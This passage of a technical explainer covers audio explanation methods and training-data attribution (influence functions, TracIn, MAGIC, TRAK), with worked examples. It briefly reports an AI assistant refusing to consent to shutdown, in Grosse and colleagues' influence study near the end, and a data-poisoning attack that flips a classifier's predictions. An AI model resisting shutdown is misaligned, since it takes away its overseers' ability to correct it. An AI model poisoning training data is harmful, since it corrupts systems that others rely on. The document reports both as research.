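A decoder trained against a classifier might also find fragments that trigger the right class but are not the evidence the classifier originally used. Two further tests partly address this. Paissan and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of the spectrograms and retrained the classifier, and accuracy fell faster than after random removal. This shows that those parts carried information about the class, but not that the original classifier used them. When they reset the classifier's layers, L-MAC's masks changed considerably, as WAM's scores did, whereas GradCAM's masks barely changed.

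### LMAC-TD: producing the waveform directly

Reusing the original phases causes audible artefacts. Suppose a bird and a car each contribute a wave of amplitude 1 at the same frequency, with the car's wave a quarter of a cycle ahead. The mixture has an amplitude of 1.41 and is an eighth of a cycle ahead of the bird's wave. A mask can reduce the amplitude to 1 but leaves the wave an eighth of a cycle too far ahead.

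*LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by producing the waveform directly. Its network encodes the recording, computes a mask from this code and the classifier's internal activity, applies the mask to the original code and decodes the result into sound. A setting α controls how the two inputs are combined, from a mask that depends only on the encoded recording (α = 0) to one that depends only on the classifier's activity (α = 1). The training loss follows L-MAC's, with a penalty on the spectrogram of the output sound.

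The table shows the results for mixtures of two sounds. "Confidence lost" is the average relative fall in the predicted class's score when the classifier receives only the kept part, counting rises as zero.

| Method | Same class from the kept part | Confidence lost | Clips where confidence rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen to Interpret | 35% | 25.7% | 5.0% |
| L-MAC | 81% | 4.8% | 60.6% |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned for sound quality | 74% | 8.1% | 45.9% |
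| LMAC-TD, α = 0.75 | 87% | 3.4% | 59.5% |
| LMAC-TD, α = 0 | 82% | 7.6% | 39.9% |

LMAC-TD and L-MAC perform similarly, and neither is better on every measure. LMAC-TD's larger lead on clips with ordinary background noise (91% to 42% for preserving the class) is doubtful, because L-MAC's 42% is hard to reconcile with its confidence loss of only 1.15% on the same clips. Several other L-MAC figures for these clips are almost exactly half of those for mixtures, so there may have been an averaging error.

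In the last row of the table, where α = 0, the mask uses no information about how the classifier processed this recording, yet it preserves the class 82% of the time. A network that has learned to isolate the louder sound can therefore do well on this test without using any information about the individual prediction.

In a study by Mancini and colleagues, 19 listeners rated LMAC-TD higher than L-MAC at α = 1 and α = 0.75. The ratings combined sound quality with how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with the predicted class. Listeners can judge both without knowing what the classifier used.

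### AnomSep: scoring the sound that the listener hears

For some tasks, the model can be built so that its output depends only on the sound it presents. Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026), in *AnomSep*, do this for security monitoring, where staff need to know which sound triggered an alarm. The method has three steps:

1. Learn a dictionary of spectral patterns from recordings of normal sounds at the site. Approximate the new spectrogram as N + R, where N comes from the dictionary and R is the remainder.
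2. Keep the fraction R²/(N² + R²) of each cell as a first estimate of the anomalous sound. If N is 3 and R is 1, this is a tenth. A neural network then refines the estimates of the normal and anomalous sounds.
3. Compute the energy of the anomalous waveform. If it reaches a threshold, raise the alarm and play that waveform.

The anomaly score is the energy of the anomalous waveform, so the alarm depends only on the sound that staff hear. The explanation doesn't show why the network assigned a sound to that waveform, and an error in this assignment affects both the alarm and the explanation.

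Shoda and colleagues added sirens, gunshots, screams and other sounds to recordings from an airport, a metro station and a public square. AnomSep's accuracy was 89–92%, similar to the 90–92% of a detector that gives only a score. AnomSep was right 69% of the time on real street recordings, half of which contained an alert signal such as a horn or siren. That was the best result in the comparison, but guessing would achieve 50%.

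### How failures show up in tests

A separator can leave traces of one source in another, and the model may respond to those traces. The most direct test is to repeat the explanation with the original instrument tracks, where they exist. In the guitar and piano experiment, the drums ranked first about equally often with the original tracks and with separated ones. For other recordings, one can add all the separated sources back together and run the model on the result. If the prediction changes, separation has altered something the model uses.

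If the separator was not trained to extract a source, that sound ends up in the wrong track or in the remainder. Haunschmid and colleagues computed this remainder by subtracting the separated sources from the mixture, and scored it as an extra unit. If the remainder scores high, or the prediction stays the same after every named source is removed, the named sources do not include the sound that matters to the prediction.

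Shoda and colleagues show how serious this can be. They prompted SAM-Audio, a general-purpose separator, to extract "Background noise" and treated the rest as anomalous. At all three sites, this gave 50% accuracy and an F1 score (which combines missed and false alarms) of 0.67, the same as a detector that raised the alarm for every clip. The dictionary alone also performed poorly, with 63–67% accuracy. In one normal clip, it assigned an airport announcement to the anomalous sound, an error the refining network corrected. AnomSep still reached 89–94% accuracy when its training for this task excluded the anomaly categories used in the test, although the networks it builds on may have been trained on them earlier.

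An explanation can also sound clear without reflecting what the classifier relied on. Listener ratings don't reveal this mismatch, but running the classifier separately on the explanation and on the remaining audio does. Paissan and colleagues fine-tuned L-MAC to keep more of the original sound. After fine-tuning, the average rating from 15 listeners for new mixtures rose from 64.0 to 67.2 out of 100, but the share of mixtures for which the classifier predicted the same class from the kept part alone fell from 81% to 74%.

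Even an explanation that passes these tests may describe a classifier that relies on the wrong sound. In *AGRI-Fidelity*, Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) added high-frequency noise to every recording of unhealthy chickens, then measured how much the parts highlighted by four explanation methods affected the prediction. On this measure, audioLIME scored 0.92 and LMAC-TD 0.91, but their scores for reliability, a second measure, were low, at 0.40 and 0.43.

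Reliability compares the parts of a spectrogram that four different networks rely on. Madabushi and colleagues randomly shift each network's highlighted parts in time and measure how much they still overlap. If all four highlight the same twentieth of a recording, random shifts leave about 0.05³, or one eight-thousandth, of the original overlap. If they all highlight a continuous hum, the overlap stays the same. The test flagged 81 of 121 unhealthy recordings, where the planted noise was present, and 19 of 139 healthy ones. It suits coughs and other brief sounds, but would wrongly reject a steady hum that was the real sign of a fault.

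### Windows in sensor and medical data

Some time series, such as body temperature, do not oscillate around zero. The plain average of an hour's temperature readings is informative, but replacing them with zero would give a value that no living patient could have. Energy is a suitable summary for vibration signals and the fast parts of a heart trace, which do oscillate around zero.

Users also have to choose between fixed windows, which all have the same length, and adaptive windows, which follow events in the signal. Consider a heart trace with beats at 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 seconds, each with a spike lasting 0.1 seconds. Fixed half-second windows divide the first three seconds like this:

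| Window (seconds) | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1.0 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.5–2.0 | 2.0–2.5 | 2.5–3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in the window | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the second beat is abnormal, its evidence is split between two windows, just as a superpixel boundary can split an important shape. Adaptive windows with boundaries halfway between neighbouring beats would contain one spike each. But they depend on a beat detector, which may miss the abnormal beat. Their lengths also vary, so their average energies are easier to compare than their totals. Fixed windows are better for comparing many patients at the same times after an event such as surgery.

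Neither kind of window captures an irregular rhythm well, because the evidence is in the spacing between beats. Replacing a window with a flat line could create a new symptom, a pause in the heartbeat. A better test would be to move the beats to equal intervals while preserving their shapes.

Researchers must also choose between fixed and adaptive units when dividing the frequency axis. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, tested explanations of a model that detects faults from the sounds of 14 types of machine. They divided the spectrum into five fixed bands of 1,600 Hz, set one band at a time to zero and measured the change in the anomaly score. They then compared these changes with each band's average attribution score. The rank correlations were 0.884 for occlusion, which hides small patches one at a time, 0.536 for GradCAM,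 0.530 for integrated gradients and 0.400 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies.

Buck and colleagues note that occlusion had an advantage because it works the same way as the test. The averages also hide large differences between machines. GradCAM's correlation was 0.922 for a toy car and −0.253 for a toy train, and integrated gradients did better than occlusion for a grinder. The comparison ignores the sign of the change, so a band that makes a machine sound faulty counts the same as one that makes it sound normal.

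They also retrained the model with one band removed at a time. On seven of the machine types, removing the lowest band reduced the AUC, the probability that a faulty recording scores higher than a normal one, from 73.5% to 63.0%. Removing the highest band raised the AUC to 76.8% on those types but lowered it from 72.0% to 69.0% on the other seven. Retraining shows which bands a model needs to learn the task, whereas setting a band to zero shows whether a trained model uses it.

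The lowest band mattered particularly for fans and bearings, but a 1,600 Hz band is too wide to show whether the model uses one narrow tone or a broad rumble. A practical compromise for these machines is to start with fixed bands, then keep halving only the important one and repeating the test until the change in the score is no longer concentrated in one half.

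## Finding the training points that influenced a prediction

To test whether a model relies on a frequency band, one silences the band and runs the model again. Testing the influence of a training point by deleting it and retraining, known as *leave-one-out retraining*, takes far more computation because every point tested needs a new model.

### What leave-one-out retraining costs

Scoring all n training points this way takes n + 1 training runs. For 10,000 skin photographs and a network that trains in an hour, that is more than a year of computing.

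Randomness in training further increases the computation needed. A network's training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. In the invented mole example, leaving out one photograph lowered the probability of malignancy from 0.80 to 0.78. Suppose this probability varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.07, which is too large to reliably detect an effect of 0.02. Averaging 200 runs with the photograph and 200 without it would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.005.

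Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that this average describes the training procedure, whereas people often want to know about the particular model they have. To measure a point's influence on that model, one can retrain without the point, with the same starting parameters and data order, so that only the removed point changes between the runs. The result may differ from the average, since a photograph can matter in one run and hardly at all on average.

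### Deriving the influence function

The *influence function* estimates, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a training point. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points with an unusually large effect on a fitted model, often in datasets with only a few dozen points. Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning. They give one point slightly more weight and derive how the best parameters change.

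1. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a data point z when the model has parameters θ. Training minimises the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), and the minimum is at θ̂.
2. Add a small extra weight ε to one training point z, and minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Setting ε = −1/n cancels the point's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.
3. At the new minimum the gradient is zero: ∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.
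4. Call the change in parameters Δ and approximate both gradients by straight lines around θ̂. Since ∇R(θ̂) = 0, this gives [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0. H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
5. For a tiny ε, the term that contains both ε and Δ is negligible. Dropping it leaves Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
6. Multiply by the gradient of the loss on the test point, the input whose prediction needs explaining. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z:

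I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The right-hand gradient measures how the loss on z changes with the parameters, and it is large for points that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts this gradient into a change in the parameters. The parameters move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because moving that way barely raises the average loss on the other training points. The left-hand gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the test loss, and ᵀ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Removing z changes the test loss by about −I/n, so a point with a negative influence was helping to lower the test loss.

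Leaving out H⁻¹ can change whether the formula rates a training point as helpful or harmful. When Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the formula without H⁻¹ rated every training image of a 7 as helpful for classifying a test 7, but the full formula rated many of them as harmful.

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training reached exactly that point.

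### Three labels by hand

The smallest useful model has one parameter θ and predicts θ for every input. With the loss ½(θ − y)² for a label y, the best θ is the mean of the labels, which is 5 for the labels 2, 4 and 9.

Removing 9 lowers the mean from 5 to 3, a change of −2. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the Hessian is 1. With ε = −1/3, the influence function estimates the change as −(−1/3) × 1 × (−4) = −1.33.

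| Label removed | New mean | Actual change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | −2.0 | −1.33 |

Every estimate is two thirds of the actual change. In general, removing a label y from n labels with mean m changes the mean by (m − y)/(n − 1), while the influence function estimates the change as (m − y)/n. The estimate is therefore (n − 1)/n of the actual change, so the relative error is 1/n, or 0.1% with 1,000 labels.

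The whole error comes from the term dropped in step 5. Removing 9 also removes a third of the curvature, leaving 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Dividing −1.33 by 2/3 gives −2.

Removing several points at once makes the errors larger. If k of the n labels are removed, their individual estimates add up to (n − k)/n of the actual change in the mean. For example, the labels 2, 4, 9 and 9 have a mean of 6. Removing both 9s lowers the mean by 3, but the two estimates add up to a drop of only 1.5.

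An influence function can estimate the change in loss less accurately than the change in prediction. For a test label of 6, removing the 9 from the original three training points raises the test loss by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5. The influence function predicts a rise of only 1.33, because it also treats the curved test loss as a straight line.

### Koh and Liang's experiments

The Hessian of a network with ten million parameters has 10¹⁴ entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid this by computing the product s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) directly. To do so, they only need to multiply the Hessian by a given list of numbers, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. One method starts with v, the gradient of the test loss, and repeatedly replaces the current estimate s with v + (1 − H)s. If H is 0.5 and v is 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching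 the correct value of 2. Once they have s for a test point, they can score the whole dataset by computing one gradient per training point.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" first checked its estimates against retraining. For a convex classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for the 500 most influential points. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential points. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and retraining started from the trained parameters instead of from scratch, which favours a method based on small local changes.

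Another version of the influence function differentiates with respect to a training point's features. In the hospital example, where four children dominated the predictions for other children, it showed that the "child" feature accounted for much of those four children's influence.

Koh and Liang used the same version to attack a classifier of dogs and fish. They made invisible changes to training images and retrained the network's top layer after each step. Altering one of the 1,800 training images reversed the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images the network had classified correctly. Altering ten training images for each test image reversed all but one of these predictions. These figures come from retrained models, so they do not depend on the accuracy of the estimates.

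In a third experiment, they flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and used *self-influence*, the influence of a training point on its own loss, to look for the errors. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

### Why the estimates disagree with retraining in deep networks

A deep network's loss is not convex and has many minima, so retraining from the start can end in a different one. The influence function describes only a small movement around the current parameters. The Hessian may also have directions with zero or negative curvature, which can make its inverse nonexistent or meaningless. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Developers also tend to stop training early, so the gradient is not zero at θ̂ and step 4 no longer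 holds.

In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining and concluded that the estimates for neural networks are often "fragile". Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that the estimates are fairly accurate, but for something other than leave-one-out retraining. They divide the disagreement into five parts:

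- **Warm start:** the influence function starts from the trained parameters, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts from the beginning.
- **Proximity:** damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- **Non-convergence:** retraining a half-trained model changes it partly because it trains for longer. Suppose training on 2, 4 and 9 stopped at 5.75. Training fully without 9 gives 3, a change of −2.75, but −0.75 of this would have happened with all three labels.
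- **Linearisation:** the influence function replaces a curve with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** the product with H⁻¹ is only approximate.

Across image, text and table data, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues therefore define a different target, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). To compute it, they start from the trained model and find parameters that raise the loss on the removed point while keeping the predictions on the training data, and the parameters themselves, close to their original values. For the model that stopped at 5.75, without damping, the PBRF for removing 9 is a change of −1.63, while the influence function gives −1.08.

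To compare the targets, they removed 20 random images, one at a time, from each network's training set of handwritten digits. For each target, the table shows the rank correlation between the influence estimates of the change in test loss and the change under that target.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
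| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, chance commonly produces correlations of about 0.2 in either direction, so the first column shows no detectable relationship. Removing a random image also tends to have a tiny effect, which noise hides more easily than the effects of the most influential points that Koh and Liang tested.

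The high correlations in the last column are not very surprising, because replacing the curves in the definition of the PBRF with straight-line and quadratic approximations gives the influence function with damping. The correlations show that these approximations are good, but not that the PBRF measures what a user wants to know. The PBRF is a reasonable target for finding mislabelled data, where a ranking of suspicious points is enough. But a patient who asks whether the diagnosis would have been the same without their record is asking what a model retrained without it would output, which the influence function cannot predict for most deep networks.

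### Tracing the loss through training

Other methods follow the path that the parameters took during training, so they don't require the model to have converged. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up how much the test loss fell each time training used a given point. Points that lowered the loss are called *proponents*, and points that raised it are called *opponents*. If each training step uses one point, the scores of all points add up to the total fall in the test loss.

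The same method works for a prediction. If the three-label model starts at θ = 0 and trains on 2, 4 and 9 in that order, moving halfway to the label each time, its prediction goes from 0 to 1, 2.5 and 5.75. The labels therefore contribute 1, 1.5 and 3.25. TracIn counts 2 as raising the prediction because training started at 0, so the score depends on the starting point. Leave-one-out retraining gave the opposite result for 2, since the mean of the labels rises when 2 is removed.

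Measuring the loss after every step would require knowing the test point during training. The practical version, TracInCP, uses *checkpoints*, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracInCP(z, z_test) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z_test, θₖ)

Here θₖ are the parameters at checkpoint k and ηₖ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If both gradients point the same way, a step that improves the model on z also improves it on the test point. The formula assumes small steps, plain gradient descent and one use of each point between checkpoints. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the version with one training point per step unrealistic, because training that way would be far too slow. Training usually uses batches, so Garima and colleagues divide the first-order estimate of each step's effect among the points in the batch.

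The choice of checkpoints affects the result. In an image classifier trained on deliberately mislabelled data, an early checkpoint helped find more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one helped find more mislabelled trucks. After convergence the gradients are tiny, so the final checkpoint adds little to the estimates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

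Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and ranked the images by self-influence. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and for representer weights, a method described below. This is good evidence that TracIn finds labelling errors, though only weak evidence that it predicts the effect of removing an image from training. Misclassified images have large gradients, which raises their scores whatever the test image. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats a warning that TracIn overestimates the influence of such outliers. Garima and colleagues filtered out misclassified examples before displaying their results.

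They also object to judging influence estimates against leave-one-out retraining. If the training data contain two nearly identical photographs, removing either one may not change the prediction, even though the two together have a large effect on it. TracIn assigns influence to both. The leave-one-out result is still correct for someone deciding whether to delete a single record.

The TracInCP formula can be applied to any labelled example, including one from outside the training data. It estimates how a training step on that example would have changed the loss on the prediction being explained, so a high score for a photograph does not show that the model trained on it.

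### Differentiating the whole training run

In the short training run that ended at 5.75, skipping the first step would give predictions of 2 and then 5.5. The first step's label, 2, therefore contributed only 0.25 to the final prediction, although TracIn credited it with 1. Each later step moved the prediction halfway to a new label, which halved what remained of the first step's contribution.

*Unrolling* methods account for this by following a small change through every later step. For plain gradient descent, a change made at step t reaches the end of training multiplied by

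(I − ηH) for step t + 1, then (I − ηH) for step t + 2, and so on.

I is the identity matrix, and H is the Hessian for the data used in each step. In the example, both later factors are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the initial contribution of 1 becomes 0.25. The Hessians are again too large to store for a big network, and approximate unrolling methods such as SOURCE replace parts of this calculation with estimates that need less computation.

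MAGIC computes the derivative exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom give every training point a weight and treat the training run as a function from these weights to the test loss. The derivative of this function is called a *metagradient*. They compute it from the last training step back to the first, using an algorithm called REPLAY. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to data for training policies by imitation, explains that REPLAY saves only some of the intermediate models and repeats training steps to recover the others when it needs them.

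Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on CIFAR-10 by removing random sets of 1% of the training images and retraining with the same seed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when they removed 20% of the data, as expected from the (n − k)/n rule for the mean. Part of MAGIC's lead may come from the choice of target, because the test scored every method on a single run, while the other methods aim to predict the average over seeds.

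MAGIC also needs *smooth* training, in which a slightly larger change to a point's weight has a slightly larger effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to modify them. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

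MAGIC needs a separate metagradient for each prediction it explains, and each one takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. It took 15 minutes for one prediction on CIFAR-10, and the rival methods were 20 to 100 times slower. Their running time hardly rises with the number of predictions, so MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 predictions. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the metagradients of many predictions at once.

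### How accurate the unrolling methods are

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured where approximate unrolling is inaccurate. They removed a training point from a single training step, continued the run as before, and compared the actual change in loss with the estimated change.

The largest correctable error came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern networks with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing a training point therefore affects later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the estimate for AdamW. The table shows rank correlations with the actual changes at the highest and lowest learning rates they tested.

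| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
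| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but the correlation can still be weak after a large relative gain. For the convolutional network at the higher learning rate, it rose sixfold to only 0.090.

Most of the remaining error came from approximating each training step by a straight line. Larger steps make the approximation worse, and the errors build up over the rest of the run. Estimates were therefore close to perfect for points used near the end of training, at all the learning rates tested on digits, but much less reliable for early points. This is a practical problem because developers choose a learning rate that trains a good model, and the estimates may fail at that rate.

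Garima and colleagues expected TracInCP to keep the same form under other optimisers. Deng and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt this, though they tested a different formula.

These correlations are well below MAGIC's 0.96, even though MAGIC also relies on a straight-line approximation. At least two differences between the experiments could explain the gap. MAGIC's training runs were smooth by design, and its test removed hundreds of points together, whereas Deng and colleagues, who did not test MAGIC, removed one point from one step.

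They also derived a formula that estimates the size of each point's error from the original run. Its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it can flag scores that need to be checked by retraining. The evidence for it comes only from two small networks trained on digits.

### Representer weights, random projections and Data Shapley

The *representer point method* writes a prediction as a sum over the training points. *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) gives each term as αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where αᵢ is the importance of training point i to the model as a whole and K measures how similar that point is to the new input x. In the usual version, K compares the activations entering the network's last layer for the two points, and αᵢ is large when a small change in the model's output for point i would greatly change the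 loss on that point.

The sum equals the prediction only if the last layer is retrained to convergence with a penalty on large weights. Adding the penalty θ²/8 to the three-label model lowers its prediction from 5 to 4. The labels 2, 4 and 9 then contribute −2.67, 0 and 6.67, which add up to 4. The label 4 contributes 0 because the new model fits it exactly. The scores therefore describe the retrained model, not the original, and they miss any influence through the earlier layers. Tsai and colleagues show that influence functions also have the form αK, with a similarity that includes the inverse Hessian.

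TRAK uses *random projection* to reduce the computation needed to compare gradients. It multiplies each gradient, which may have millions of entries, by a random matrix to get a much shorter list. Products between the short lists approximate those between the original gradients. Garima and colleagues used the same method to store gradients for 1.28 million ImageNet photographs as lists of 1,472 numbers. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, TRAK averages over several models or checkpoints and needs one gradient per example from each. Ten checkpoints, 50,000 training images and 100 test images would require 501,000 gradients. The stored lists for the training images can be reused for every new prediction.

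*Data Shapley* applies the Shapley value to training points instead of regions, and to a model's performance instead of its output. This requires training models on many subsets of the points. Tsai and colleagues note that Data Shapley values a point for the whole model, not for one prediction, but the same calculation works for a single prediction. If the three-label model predicts 0 without any data, the Shapley values of 2, 4 and 9 are −0.58, 0.92 and 4.67. Identical copies of a point always receive equal values, and neither copy's value drops to zero just because the other exists.

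| Method | 2 | 4 | 9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Influence function | −1.0 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| TracIn, one pass from 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 5.75 |
| MAGIC, same pass | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Representer weights, with penalty | −2.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 4 |
| Shapley value | −0.58 | 0.92 | 4.67 | 5 |

In this table, a positive number means that having the label raises the prediction. All six methods rank 9 first, but they differ on whether 2 and 4 raise or lower the prediction. Each method is correct for its own comparison, so a list of influential points needs to specify what it means for a point to be absent.

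### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | One training run per point and seed | Small models, or a few suspected points |
| Influence function | Final parameters, gradients and products with the Hessian | Convex models at their minimum, or a search for suspicious labels in a network |
| TracInCP | Checkpoints, learning rates and gradients | A quick search for wrong labels when checkpoints exist |
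| Representer weights | Last-layer activity and a retrained last layer | Models in which only the last layer was trained |
| TRAK | Several models or checkpoints and their projected gradients | Many predictions from the same training data |
| Data Shapley | Models trained on many subsets | Valuing the data for a small model, especially with near-copies |
| Approximate unrolling | A record of the run, including its data order and optimiser | Late or short training at a low learning rate |
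| MAGIC | A smooth, repeatable run and three to five times its cost per prediction | A few important predictions from one particular model |

For the mole photograph, the choice of method depends on what the dermatologist's hospital needs. To clean the archive, the developers could rank all 10,000 photographs with TracInCP and have someone check the labels of the top few hundred. To find out whether this network would still have classified the mole as malignant without one clinic's photographs, they need MAGIC or a retraining run with the same seed. Removing one clinic requires only one retraining run, which takes an hour and gives the answer directly, however many photographs the clinic supplied.

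## Tracing language-model outputs to training text and testing the result

Running the same retraining experiment on a large language model would take weeks or months on thousands of processors, which is impractical for explaining one answer.

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it, and it writes by repeating this step. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each token. An answer can therefore be the test point and a passage of training text the training point. But each gradient now has billions of entries, and *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, can cover trillions of words. Developers usually pretrain a model only once, so they have no second model for comparison.

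### Making the influence formula affordable

Until 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

They did this by factoring the curvature in the Hessian. In one layer of a network, the gradient of the weight from input i to output j is the input's activity aᵢ times gⱼ, the rate at which the loss changes with that output. The curvature linking this weight to the weight from input k to output l depends on the average of aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ over the training data. The factored version, K-FAC, replaces this with the average of aᵢaₖ multiplied by the average of gⱼgₗ. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a trillion curvature entries,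 but the two factors have only a million entries each. Inverting them separately gives the inverse of their product. However, K-FAC ignores any dependence between the inputs and the output gradients.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which makes another pass over the data to correct its estimate of how sharply the loss curves in each direction. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and orders of magnitude faster, since the older method can need thousands of steps per output. However, they measured accuracy against the PBRF, so this result does not show that the scores predict the effect of retraining.

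The training gradients are the other large expense. Grosse and colleagues computed each passage's gradient once and compared it with dozens of outputs before discarding it. A different solution is to compress the gradients and store them, as TRAK does. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for a model with 8 billion parameters and its entire training set of 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, treats each passage as follows:

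1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage, and divide each entry by its typical size during training.
2. Shorten the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. Apply an approximate curvature correction. This also weakens components that all the test prompts share, such as the wording of a question template.
4. Scale the list to length 1.

The passage's score is the dot product of its list and the output's list. The full gradients for 365 million passages would contain about 3 × 10¹⁸ numbers. The compressed gradients contain 2.4 × 10¹³, which would take up roughly 48 terabytes at two bytes per number.

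Scaling keeps passages with large gradients from dominating every list. Suppose the output's gradient is (1, 0), and two passages have the gradients (6, 8) and (1, 0). The unscaled products are 6 and 1, so the first passage ranks higher even though its gradient points mostly in another direction. After each gradient is scaled to length 1, the products are 0.6 and 1, and the second passage ranks higher.

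It takes less computation to score only the passages that a search engine selects. Grosse and colleagues tried TF-IDF, which counts the words a passage shares with the output and gives rare words more weight. This search cannot find a passage that shares no words with the output, however influential the passage was.

The amount of computation needed varies with how much text a method searches. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a library that ran three gradient-based methods on a 110-billion-parameter model using four H200 processors. In this benchmark, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens each, about a quarter of a million tokens in all. The other current open libraries for this work are Kronfluence, LogIX and Bergson.

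In the best-known example from Grosse and colleagues, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages included one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and one about an Israeli coalition government. These passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which the spaceship computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

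The comparison suggests that larger models generalise from themes as well as words. But the calculation covered only the pretrained model, and the assistant had gone through further training, called *fine-tuning*. The calculation also used only some of the model's layers and a fraction of the training text, so it may have missed even more influential passages. No one retrained the model without the Hal passage to check whether the answer would change.

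### Training the model on its own output

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the calculation. Their method, DABGO, asks how learning the output would affect the model's loss on the training text:

1. Make two copies of the trained model.
2. Train one copy on the generated text for ten steps, so that its loss on that text falls. Train the other in the opposite direction, so that the loss rises. Parameters that matter a lot for the training data move less, which limits the damage to everything else the model has learned.
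3. Compute each training passage's loss under both copies, and rank the passages by the absolute difference.

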